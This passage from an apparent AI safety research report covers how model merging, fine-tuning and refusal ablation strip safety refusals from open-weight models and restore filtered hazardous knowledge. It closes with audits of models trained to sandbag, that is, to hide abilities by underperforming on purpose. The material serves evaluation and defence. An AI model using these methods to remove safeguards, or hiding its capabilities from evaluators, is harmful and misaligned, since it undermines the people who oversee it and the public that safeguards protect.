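Gemma had the best score on the fixed list, yet more than half of the disguised requests got through. The unmerged model was just as weak, so the problem existed before the merge. The same is true of the smaller Qwen model. Only the larger Qwen model did noticeably worse after the maths merge, and the difference of 8 requests out of 50 could be chance. An evaluator who had tried disguised requests on the original models would have found most of the weakness before they were merged.

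However, merging with an uncensored model can greatly weaken real resistance. Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 16% of the disguised requests before such a merge and 72% after.

### Steering a model through its weights

In these experiments, refusals changed because of which parent somebody added. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use similar arithmetic to change one chosen behaviour. Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They fine-tune one copy of a model on sycophantic answers and another on the opposite, and subtract the second from the first:

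$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,w$$

The two copies are trained on similar questions, so the subtraction should cancel much of what they share and leave the difference in behaviour. A positive $k$ makes the model more sycophantic and a negative $k$ makes it less so.

Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy, to deliberately make a model misbehave, and to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. They compared it with *activation steering*, which leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the model's hidden states each time it runs. Weight steering often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples. On sycophancy, it was better at changing the substance of an answer as well as its tone.

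In another experiment, Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse school maths problems, then asked it harmful questions worded like maths problems. Steering the weights towards refusal worked, but activation steering based on the same examples did not. Ordinary training that mixed in some refusals also did surprisingly well. The tasks in all these experiments were fairly simple, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests, so the results are weak evidence about whether a steered model could still do a long, difficult task.

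The same directions might help to detect a dangerous fine-tune. Fierro and Roger made an "evil" direction $w$ and compared it with the weight change $\tau$ from a fine-tuning run:

$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau \cdot w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means fine-tuning moved the weights in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means the two directions are unrelated. With a few exceptions, the comparison identified the models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one field to others. It needed no prompt that made the models misbehave. Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary.

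Ma and colleagues tried a related check for lost refusals. They used an uncensored model to estimate which directions in the weights control refusal, then measured how much of another model's task vector lay along them. The share was 99% for an uncensored model made in the same way as the first, and about 0.1% for fine-tunes in maths, programming, medicine, finance and law. But across six public uncensored versions of Qwen, the share ranged from 99% down to 0.1%, and the model with the lowest share gave harmful answers to 63% of requests. So although a high share is good reason to suspect a model, a low share is little evidence that it is safe to merge.

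### Merging can also restore refusals

Song and Zheng point out that the same arithmetic lets a merge add safety as well as remove it. This is useful to developers because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and its rate of unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 28.3%.

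For each layer, their method subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to approximate the direction in which safety training moved them, then checks how well the new fine-tuning fits that direction. Where the fit is poor, it merges the layer with the same layer from a model fine-tuned on safe answers. This lowered the share of unsafe answers to 8.8%, while the model's maths score stayed at about 78%. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the test on four models and two subjects. The share of unsafe answers fell in all eight cases, and in six it ended below the original chat model's.

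These tests used fixed prompts. When Ma and colleagues applied a version of SafeMERGE to their merge of Qwen with an uncensored model, harmful answers on the fixed list fell from 46% to 17%, slightly below the original Qwen's rate. Against disguised requests, the repaired merge still failed 74% of the time, about as often as the original. The repair therefore returned the merge to roughly Qwen's original level of safety, which was already weak against disguised requests.

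The paper's own method, which removes the part of a task vector that lies along the refusal directions, had the same limit. It also failed on an uncensored model made in a different way, where harmful answers fell only from 47% to 45%.

Restoring refusals through merging can damage a model's other skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model. One had learnt to refuse disguised harmful requests, and the other to grade how harmful a request was. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly. Fine-tuning for refusal had changed the weights more than fine-tuning for grading, and these larger changes overwhelmed the grading skill. A model like this may refuse often without being able to tell which requests it should refuse.

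*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that, in tests of sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, merging to improve alignment could make the models' writing worse even when overall scores seemed to improve.

Safety-aware merging is useful to a company or hobbyist who wants to add a skill to a model and keep its refusals, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove them, because nobody can make that person use it.

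### What lost refusals do to a recorded score

How a lost refusal affects the elicitation gap depends on which version of the model the evaluators tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing both a version that never refuses, to estimate what the model can do, and the version with safeguards, to see how well they hold. If the first is dangerous and the second refuses reliably, a company may be able to offer the model through a monitored interface, but publishing the weights would be unsafe.

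If evaluators tested only the version with refusals, they can still limit the possible error by counting them. Let $S$ be the share of tasks the model completed, $r$ the share it refused, and $S_0$ the share it would have completed if it never refused. At worst it would have failed every refused task, and at best it would have completed them all:

$$S \le S_0 \le S + r$$

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20. After a merge that only removes refusals, it could complete anywhere from 40 to 60. If the model had refused none, the same merge would leave its score at 40. If it had completed 5 and refused 90, the range would be 5 to 95, and the test would provide almost no information about its ability.

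*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, gave a low harmfulness score to Gemma 2B, one of the smallest models it tested. The score was low mainly because the model refused between 63% and 92% of requests, depending on the attack. When an attack succeeded, the model's answers were about as specific as those of larger models. Specific instructions can still be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the small model was equally capable.

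The calculation assumes that evaluators can recognise a refusal. If a model instead gives a vague or half-hearted answer, which looks like an ordinary failure, the true upper limit is higher than $S + r$.

Testing a version without refusals avoids this problem only if the version really doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta described some cyber tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude for its weapons tests but didn't say how often it refused. OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards, while Google published dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. These were the practices in early 2025, when outside evaluators mostly tested models through the companies' interfaces, with safeguards in place.

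Removing a model's refusals can also damage its abilities, which would make the recorded score too low. Based on Bowen and colleagues' definition, evaluators could check that the version without refusals does at least as well as the released model on harmless tasks, where neither refuses. They should also compare any later merge with the version without refusals, so that they don't mistake lost refusals for a new skill.

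## What have fine-tuning attacks shown, and do they cover merging?

Several groups have fine-tuned open-weight models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Fine-tuning cheaply removes refusals and restores most of the knowledge that developers tried to delete from a finished model. In OpenAI's test of its own model, fine-tuning added only a little new skill. None of the main studies merged models, so their results limit what a merge could do only if the evaluators' fine-tuning was at least as good as the training used in models that other people publish later.

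### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, with about 120 billion weights, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical experts, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model this good from scratch.

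The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and general test scores held up. They also trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, with access to a command line. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model with "High" capability can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

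The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

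The hacking version scored slightly higher on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

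Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the other models were not maliciously fine-tuned or given the same tools. But the researchers thought they might not have brought out gpt-oss's full capability, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

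The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it adopted. METR's main remaining concern was that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI would not disclose what scores would count as High. Outsiders therefore could not check how far below the threshold o3 was, or how much room that left for gpt-oss to improve.

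### What has changed since 2025

Every model that Wallace and colleagues evaluated in their study was well below High on cyber tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance (Thinking Machines, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Open-weight models followed within months, and GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits unaided. A result from gpt-oss is therefore poor evidence about what fine-tuning could do to a model that can already do this.

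Wallace and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that if developers compare each new model only with existing open-weight models, small increases in capability could add up to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made this comparison for its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. It ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company considers such a finding important but not sufficient.

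An open-weight model can also become more dangerous while its released weights stay the same, because attackers can use stronger models that appear later to help train it. For example, OpenAI used o3 to prepare some of its biology training material. But fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 did not improve its hacking scores.

### What refusals hide

Few developers go as far as OpenAI did, and a cheaper test covers only the removal of safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied one to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They estimated how dangerous each model was by multiplying two measurements:

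$$E = A \times C$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and $C$ is the share of openly harmful requests it answers. The WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, and the researchers took the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer, so a refusal could not lower $A$.

Removing the safeguards hardly affected $A$. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. But removing them raised $C$ from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If a model with 85% accuracy went from answering 5% of harmful requests to answering 95%, $E$ would rise from 0.04 to 0.81. For a model with 55% accuracy, it would rise from 0.03 to 0.52. The two models would therefore look almost equally harmless until their safeguards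 were removed.

These figures are rough because a model that guessed every answer and never refused would score 0.25, and because knowing the answer to a harmless question is easier than giving usable help with a weapon. Under the formula, though, a merge that only removes refusals can raise $C$ to 1 at most, so $E$ cannot exceed the accuracy that evaluators have already measured.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by ordinary fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly so that the model can no longer use an internal signal associated with refusing. Refusal ablation is the closest method to merging in these studies because it needs no training, although it involves no second model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the Llama models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation barely changed them. An evaluator who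 tried only fine-tuning could therefore have underestimated what the models could do without refusals.

A more recent study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tried many more attacks, testing 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. Eight fine-tune the weights, some on harmful examples and some on harmless ones, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth.

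That condition matters because a badly damaged model can appear dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it, one version of Qwen3 8B became very willing to answer, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, at least one attack on each of the 21 models, including five with extra defences against tampering, produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards specific and convincing answers. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

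A defence's apparent strength depended heavily on how hard the researchers attacked it. One defence for Qwen3 8B, tuned to resist a weakened attack, reduced that attack's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in the same comparison kept the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier research, where developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best last only several hundred when other groups attack them.

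TamperBench measures the loss of refusals rather than dangerous capabilities, and it includes no merges. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists merging among the changes that a worst-case analysis has to cover, alongside fine-tuning, steering and several others, so all these studies are incomplete by that standard.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators cannot test every future attack, so it would help if the attacks they run predicted how well the others would work. Che and colleagues studied this using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, and treated the prompts as stand-ins for attacks that evaluators had not foreseen.

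The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then contributed prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could achieve. It may do the same for unknown merges, but the study didn't test any, and a merge, unlike a prompt, can bring in another model's training.

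Another reason not to generalize from the result is that all 65 versions had suppressed knowledge, which fine-tuning is good at recovering. On the original Llama model, whose knowledge was intact, the best prompt attack raised the biology score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. The fine-tuning was brief, and longer training might have done better, but a fine-tuning attack does not necessarily find the highest score a model can reach.

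### Knowledge deleted afterwards, and knowledge left out from the start

A developer can filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never acquires it, or use unlearning to remove it after training. The two approaches have differed greatly in how well they resist fine-tuning attacks.

In 2024 several groups, including Deeb and Roger, showed that a little fine-tuning could bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Che and colleagues later compared eight unlearning methods, and the table shows four of them. Guessing would score 25%.

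| Model | Biology score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting resisted the prompts almost completely, so it would have passed a test that used only prompts. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid every method that left the model useful, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most resistant, but the model it produced often had difficulty producing fluent text.

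Filtering is much harder to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning hazardous biology as methods applied after training did. But the developer has to filter thoroughly. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data was not reduced this way.

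An attacker may be able to reverse even thorough filtering with little effort. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of words, some with viral proteins included and some with them filtered out. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

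Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. Training that model took about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and restoring the ability took less than 0.5% as many. The cost rose with model size, so restoring the ability in a much larger model would cost more.

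In an earlier experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 6.9 billion weights that had been trained on filtered data. Recovering the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 steps, far more than unlearning withstands, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would now cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Those may be the main obstacles left, and a merge can get around both if somebody else has already published the fine-tuned model.

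AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. That justification is weaker if one person's fine-tuning can restore the filtered knowledge for everyone.

### Can arithmetic restore what a model never learnt?

Weight arithmetic cannot supply facts that none of the parents contains. This follows from a basic result in information theory: processing data can lose information about where the data came from, but cannot add any. Let $D$ be the documents that the developer filtered out, and let $I(X;D)$ be the number of bits of information that $X$ carries about them. If somebody draws up a list of $N$ merging recipes, tests each one on questions about the missing subject and keeps the best, then

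$$I(\theta_{\text{merged}};D) \le I(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T;D) + \log_2 N$$

The last term covers the information that the choice of recipe can provide. With 1,000 recipes, this is about 10 bits, as much as the answers to five four-option multiple-choice questions. An evolutionary search, which uses each round of scores to design the next recipes, can gain more information, but only from the scores. Fine-tuning has no such limit because the attacker trains the model on the missing documents.

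The inequality concerns information, not ability, so a merge could still gain ability in two ways. First, a parent may contain knowledge it cannot use well, and merging may make that knowledge usable, as when the Japanese maths merge made existing mathematical skill usable in another language. Second, a model may infer missing facts from what it does know. Thinking Machines raises this as a doubt about filtering in general, because a capable model might infer what the developer removed. A merge that improved a filtered model's reasoning could help it do so.

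Otherwise, the merge has to import the knowledge from a parent, and filtering makes suitable parents harder to find. The usual merging methods will not work with an unfiltered model trained separately, even one with the same design, because its units do not line up with those of the filtered model. The attacker needs another descendant of the filtered base that somebody has fine-tuned on the missing subject, perhaps for legitimate research.

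Unlearning has no such protection. The model before unlearning almost perfectly matches the model after it, so it would be an obvious choice to merge with it. But if the earlier weights are public, an attacker can use them directly, and would need a merge only to keep some skill that the newer version had gained.

A plain average might not carry the knowledge into the merged model. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) reports that averaging preserved what both models had learnt but tended to lose what only one had. But those experiments used simple shortcuts planted in small models. Giving one parent a larger merge coefficient might also keep more of its knowledge.

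Evidence is mixed on whether merging can recover lost skills. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a fine-tuned model with its base as a common way to recover general abilities that fine-tuning damaged. One such merge restored the ability to follow instructions in a language model fine-tuned on animal sounds. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that merging Qwen2.5 Coder 7B with its base did not reduce forgetting. The researchers suspect that the two sets of weights had drifted too far apart. If they are right, merging should undo light unlearning more easily than it undoes the effects of long further training.

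### Merges on a test of hazardous knowledge

Direct measurements of merged models on dangerous capability tests are hard to find. The closest is the WMDP experiment by Hu and colleagues, who blended chat models with their own bases and described the scores as relatively flat. The individual figures show a small but fairly steady gain:

| Model | Base | Chat version | Nine blends |
|---|---|---|---|
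| Gemma 3 12B | 56.2% | 56.4% | 57.2% to 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 58.4% | 60.7% to 62.5% |

All nine Gemma blends beat both parents. The test has nearly 4,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and one blend's two-point lead could be luck. Nine leads make luck less likely, though not as much as nine separate experiments would, because neighbouring blends have similar weights and probably give mostly the same answers.

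The best Gemma blend beat its better parent by 2.4 points on WMDP and by 1.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a general test. The gain may have little to do with weapons, because blending seems to have made the model slightly better at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also warns that a high score does not prove a model can help with a weapon. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps.

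### Does strong fine-tuning set a limit for merges?

If fine-tuning always reached at least as high a score as merging, evaluators could attack a model the way OpenAI did and ignore merges. In principle there is a good argument for this. A merge is one possible setting of the model's weights, and fine-tuning can move the weights anywhere. The best setting overall must therefore score at least as high as the best merge:

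$$\max_{\text{all }\theta} S(\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{merges}} S(\theta)$$

Fine-tuning is also a more direct search than merging, because every step calculates how to adjust each of the model's billions of weights, while a search for a merge usually adjusts a handful of coefficients. When Zhou and Rodolà trained one adapter on two tasks together, it found far more secret words than any merge of two separately trained adapters. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally worked better than merging when both could use the same data.

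The inequality compares the best possible results, but an evaluator has only the results of particular training runs. Those can fall well short of the best possible, so a merge could still beat them. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, fine-tuning damaged the models more than an edit without training did. OpenAI's training for hacking produced almost no gain, even though OpenAI assumed a generous budget.

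The comparison is also fair only if evaluators and attackers have the same data. After a release, companies and hobbyists fine-tune the model for their own purposes, and some of them publish the results. Suppose evaluators spend $2 million attacking a model before its release. Over the next year, three companies each spend $3 million training it for legitimate purposes, such as debugging software, and publish their versions. An attacker can then merge the three for almost nothing, and the merged model draws on $9 million of training and on data the evaluators never had. Merges usually lose part of what each parent model learnt, but the attacker's own budget no longer limits how much training goes into the model.

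OpenAI's study did not cover this possibility. METR notes that its review excluded improvements to the model by a better-funded organisation, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model and releases the new weights. The start-up might have no harmful intent.

OpenAI's gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skill at long tasks, such as managing time and using tools, and more training on hacking exercises did not fix this. Commercial developers have strong reasons to improve those skills. If one of them published a version of gpt-oss that was much better at long tasks, merging it with a hacking specialist might help where OpenAI's training did not.

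Even then, an attacker might not need the merge. They could fine-tune the improved version for hacking instead, which would often work better. Much of the danger therefore comes from the published descendants. Merging adds to it mainly when the attacker lacks the data or skill to fine-tune, or wants to combine abilities from several descendants.

How well fine-tuning results show the most a merge could add depends on what the merge changes. OpenAI's training brought refusals close to zero, so a merge could gain almost nothing more by removing them. For unlearned knowledge, fine-tuning on the missing subject gives a good estimate. The limit is least reliable for new skills, where it holds only if the evaluators' training covered the same skills at least as well as every compatible model that anyone later publishes, which nobody can check on release day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global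 AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the broader problem of rigorously estimating a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering as unsolved.

An attacker can also merge models first and then fine-tune the result. In Yang and colleagues' image experiments, this worked better than fine-tuning the base model. An attacker who starts by merging fine-tuned versions of the released model could therefore exceed the score that evaluators reach by fine-tuning the released model itself.

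## How could an evaluator measure the gain from merging?

An evaluator could make many merges, pick the best on one set of questions, and compare it on a second set with its parent models and a fine-tuned model made with the same resources. Each step follows published practice in elicitation or merging research, but the combination is a proposal, not an established protocol. The main difficulty is finding parent models, because nobody outside the company has fine-tuned the model before its release, so the models that people will later merge it with do not exist yet.

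The nearest official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not explain how to test merges. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It covers automatically marked tests and leaves long tasks with tools to other documents. METR (2024) published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities on such tasks, but these don't explain how to test merges either. METR described its advice as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed it.

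### The starting model and its parents

Evaluators should start from the strongest version of the model they can make by fine-tuning, with its refusals removed so that a merge cannot score higher just by removing them. METR recommends using whichever fine-tuned version scores highest. Evaluators can look for it by trying dozens of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack in TamperBench. The other models in the merge may still refuse harmful requests, and the merged model can inherit those refusals, so evaluators can apply refusal ablation to every merge before testing it.

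The evaluator should merge the model with others that share its base and have skills the dangerous task requires. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (Su and Geiping, 2025) used TIES to merge versions of Llama 2 that specialised in maths, programming and following instructions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, ranged from 1% to 64.5% depending on which models were combined. For the maths and programming pair alone, it ranged from 34.9% to 64.5% depending on the settings. An evaluator who tried only one merge could easily have concluded that merging ruins a model's maths.

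To avoid choosing parents that suit a conclusion, evaluators can write down rules for selecting the parents, merging methods and coefficients before they see any scores. For example, they could take the best public model in each of five relevant subjects. The Network recommends this kind of preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. When Zhou and Rodolà compared how quickly broad and narrow misbehaviour faded in a merge, they similarly fixed the range of mixing ratios in which a merge would still be useful before looking at the differences. They also reported the results outside that range.

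An attacker would try merges beyond a fixed list of recipes, and an evolutionary search will often find a better merge than the listed recipes produce. Evaluators can include such a search if they fix its budget in advance and run it only on the questions set aside for choosing a merge.

### Separating the questions

The best of many merges tends to score higher on the questions used to choose it than it would on new ones. The Network recommends dividing a test into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators read the model's answers to a handful of exploratory questions by hand, use 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The Network considers failing to separate tuning questions from final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

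The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a test of merges may need more final questions. If a test has 100 tasks and evaluators keep 25 for the end, the final score of a model that can solve half of such tasks will have a standard error of 10 percentage points. That is larger than most gains researchers have found from merging.

Two datasets with different names may still overlap. Su and Geiping used a dataset called GSMPlus to search for a merge that was good at maths, then tested the best one on GSM8K, where it scored 4.24 points higher than its best parent. But GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so the search may have favoured merges that happened to do well on those problems.

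Evaluators can use the exploratory questions to catch failures that have little to do with ability. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a bug fix or a little training would fix it, such as a refusal or an answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should correct these failures in both the parents and the merges. Otherwise, a merge that only formats its answers better will seem to have gained a skill.

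### What to compare the merge with

Let $m$ be the merge that did best on the tuning questions, $p$ the parent that did best on them, and $f$ a model that the evaluators fine-tuned for the same task. The final questions then give two measures of the gain:

$$G_{\text{parent}} = S(m) - S(p), \qquad G_{\text{training}} = S(m) - S(f)$$

The first measures how far the merge exceeds the best model that people could have used without merging. The second measures how far it exceeds what evaluators would have found with ordinary fine-tuning. Evaluators should publish every parent's final score but choose $p$ by its tuning score. If they picked the highest of five final scores, they would tend to pick a parent that scored high by chance and so understate the gain.

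For a fair comparison, $f$ needs the same total compute budget as the search for $m$, including the computation used to test all the merges. For a model with 70 billion weights, testing 150 merges on 500 questions each takes as much computation as fine-tuning on 25 million tokens. The parents' training doesn't need to count, because an attacker doesn't have to do it. Evaluators could also fine-tune $m$, since an attacker can use both methods.

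A random change to the weights is a useful control. If it improves the starting model as much as a specialist parent does, the improvement did not come from the specialist's skill. Zhou and Rodolà mixed some of their adapters with random ones of the same size to separate the effect of diluting an adapter from the effect of the particular adapter it was mixed with.

Suppose the final test has 100 tasks. The merge solves 46, the best parent 38 and the fine-tuned model 44. The merge solved 14 tasks that the parent failed, and the parent solved 6 that the merge failed. The standard error of the difference between them is

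$$\frac{\sqrt{14+6-(14-6)^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 points, so luck could just about explain the merge's lead of 8 points over its parent. Its lead of 2 points over the fine-tuned model is too small to mean anything. Evaluators who had only fine-tuned the model would have recorded almost the same score, so in this case merging would open little or no elicitation gap.

AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, and the Network advises recording every setting that evaluators tried and discarded. For merges, the share that fail also indicates how much effort an attacker would need. If 100 of 150 merges beat the best parent, an amateur would probably find one quickly, but if only one did, an attacker would need a good way to search. METR suggests asking another team to try to beat the evaluators' score.

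### A test with 150 merges

Suppose a developer has five parent models: its own strongest version without refusals, and four specialists. The evaluators merge each of the ten possible pairs with three methods (task arithmetic, TIES and SLERP) and try five coefficients or mixing ratios with each method, which gives 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 merges.

Making the merges costs very little, but experts may have to mark the answers. Suppose they charge $40 an answer, and the test has 100 tuning tasks and 100 final tasks. The evaluators could instead screen the merges with an automatic multiple-choice test that costs $10 per merge, then send only the top ten to the experts:

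| Item (invented prices) | Experts mark all 150 merges | Experts mark the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice screening | none | $1,500 |
| Marking the merges on the tuning tasks | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| Fine-tuning a model with an equal budget | $600,000 | $41,500 |
| Marking the five parents on the tuning tasks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Marking the best merge, the parents and the fine-tuned model on the final tasks | $28,000 | $28,000 |
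| Total | $1,248,000 | $131,000 |

Researchers already use screening to find good merges. Su and Geiping's program first tested each recipe on a few questions and dropped the weak ones, so only 17% of 500 trials needed the full set. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) calculated that a search of 1,000 merges, like the one that produced the Japanese maths model, would take over a month on one consumer graphics card. They cut the computation 50-fold by testing each merge on 2% of the questions and estimating how it would do on the rest.

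But the cheap test may reject the merge that matters. Song and Zheng warn that a merge search depends on the quality of its scoring, and that a poor stand-in for the real goal can lead it to the wrong recipe. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, the chance of keeping the merge that experts would have ranked first depends on how strongly the two tests are correlated:

| Correlation between the cheap test and the expert test | Chance that the best merge is among the ten kept |
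|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.3 | about 25% |
| 0.5 | about 40% |
| 0.8 | about 80% |

Averages are especially risky for tasks with many steps. Suppose the screening test covers each of ten steps in an attack. One merge gets nine steps right every time and the last step right 10% of the time, so it averages 91%. Another gets each step right 90% of the time, so it averages 90%. The first merge has the higher average, but if any mistake ruins the attempt, it completes the attack only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the second. Multiplying the ten scores instead of averaging them would rank the merges correctly.

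The estimates in *MERGE³* carry a related risk because they are based on treating a merged model's abilities as a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. Mencattini and colleagues found that this worked well for predicting scores on ordinary benchmarks. But it could easily miss a skill that appears only in the merged model.

As a safeguard, the evaluators could send the experts the best merge from each of the ten pairs instead of the top ten overall. This costs the same and keeps every pair of parents in the test. The evaluators could also have experts mark a random sample of 20 rejected merges for another $80,000. If a tenth of the rejects were better than the winner, the sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time. The sample would expose a bad screening test, but if only one of the 140 rejects were exceptional, it would have a one-in-seven chance of being included.

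### Checking the method on hidden skills

If the best merge shows no gain, either merging adds no skill or the evaluators' method failed to find it. To tell these apart, they can test the method on a model with a hidden skill they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers measured the full skill with the password, then measured how much of that skill other methods recovered without the password.

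Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When a weaker model wrote the examples, performance often stayed far below its full level, however many were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of whether each answer is right, recovered most of the programming skill but did worse in maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

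In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed abilities by deliberately underperforming on some tests. A second team had to identify those two. After up to 160 hours of work on prompts, transcripts and the models' internal signals, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It was then allowed to train the models, and after up to 80 more hours it got two right.

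Training on one correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it also raised the scores of some harmless decoys, so an increase did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Merging has the same problem, because a merged model could score higher due to clearer formatting or a small general improvement.

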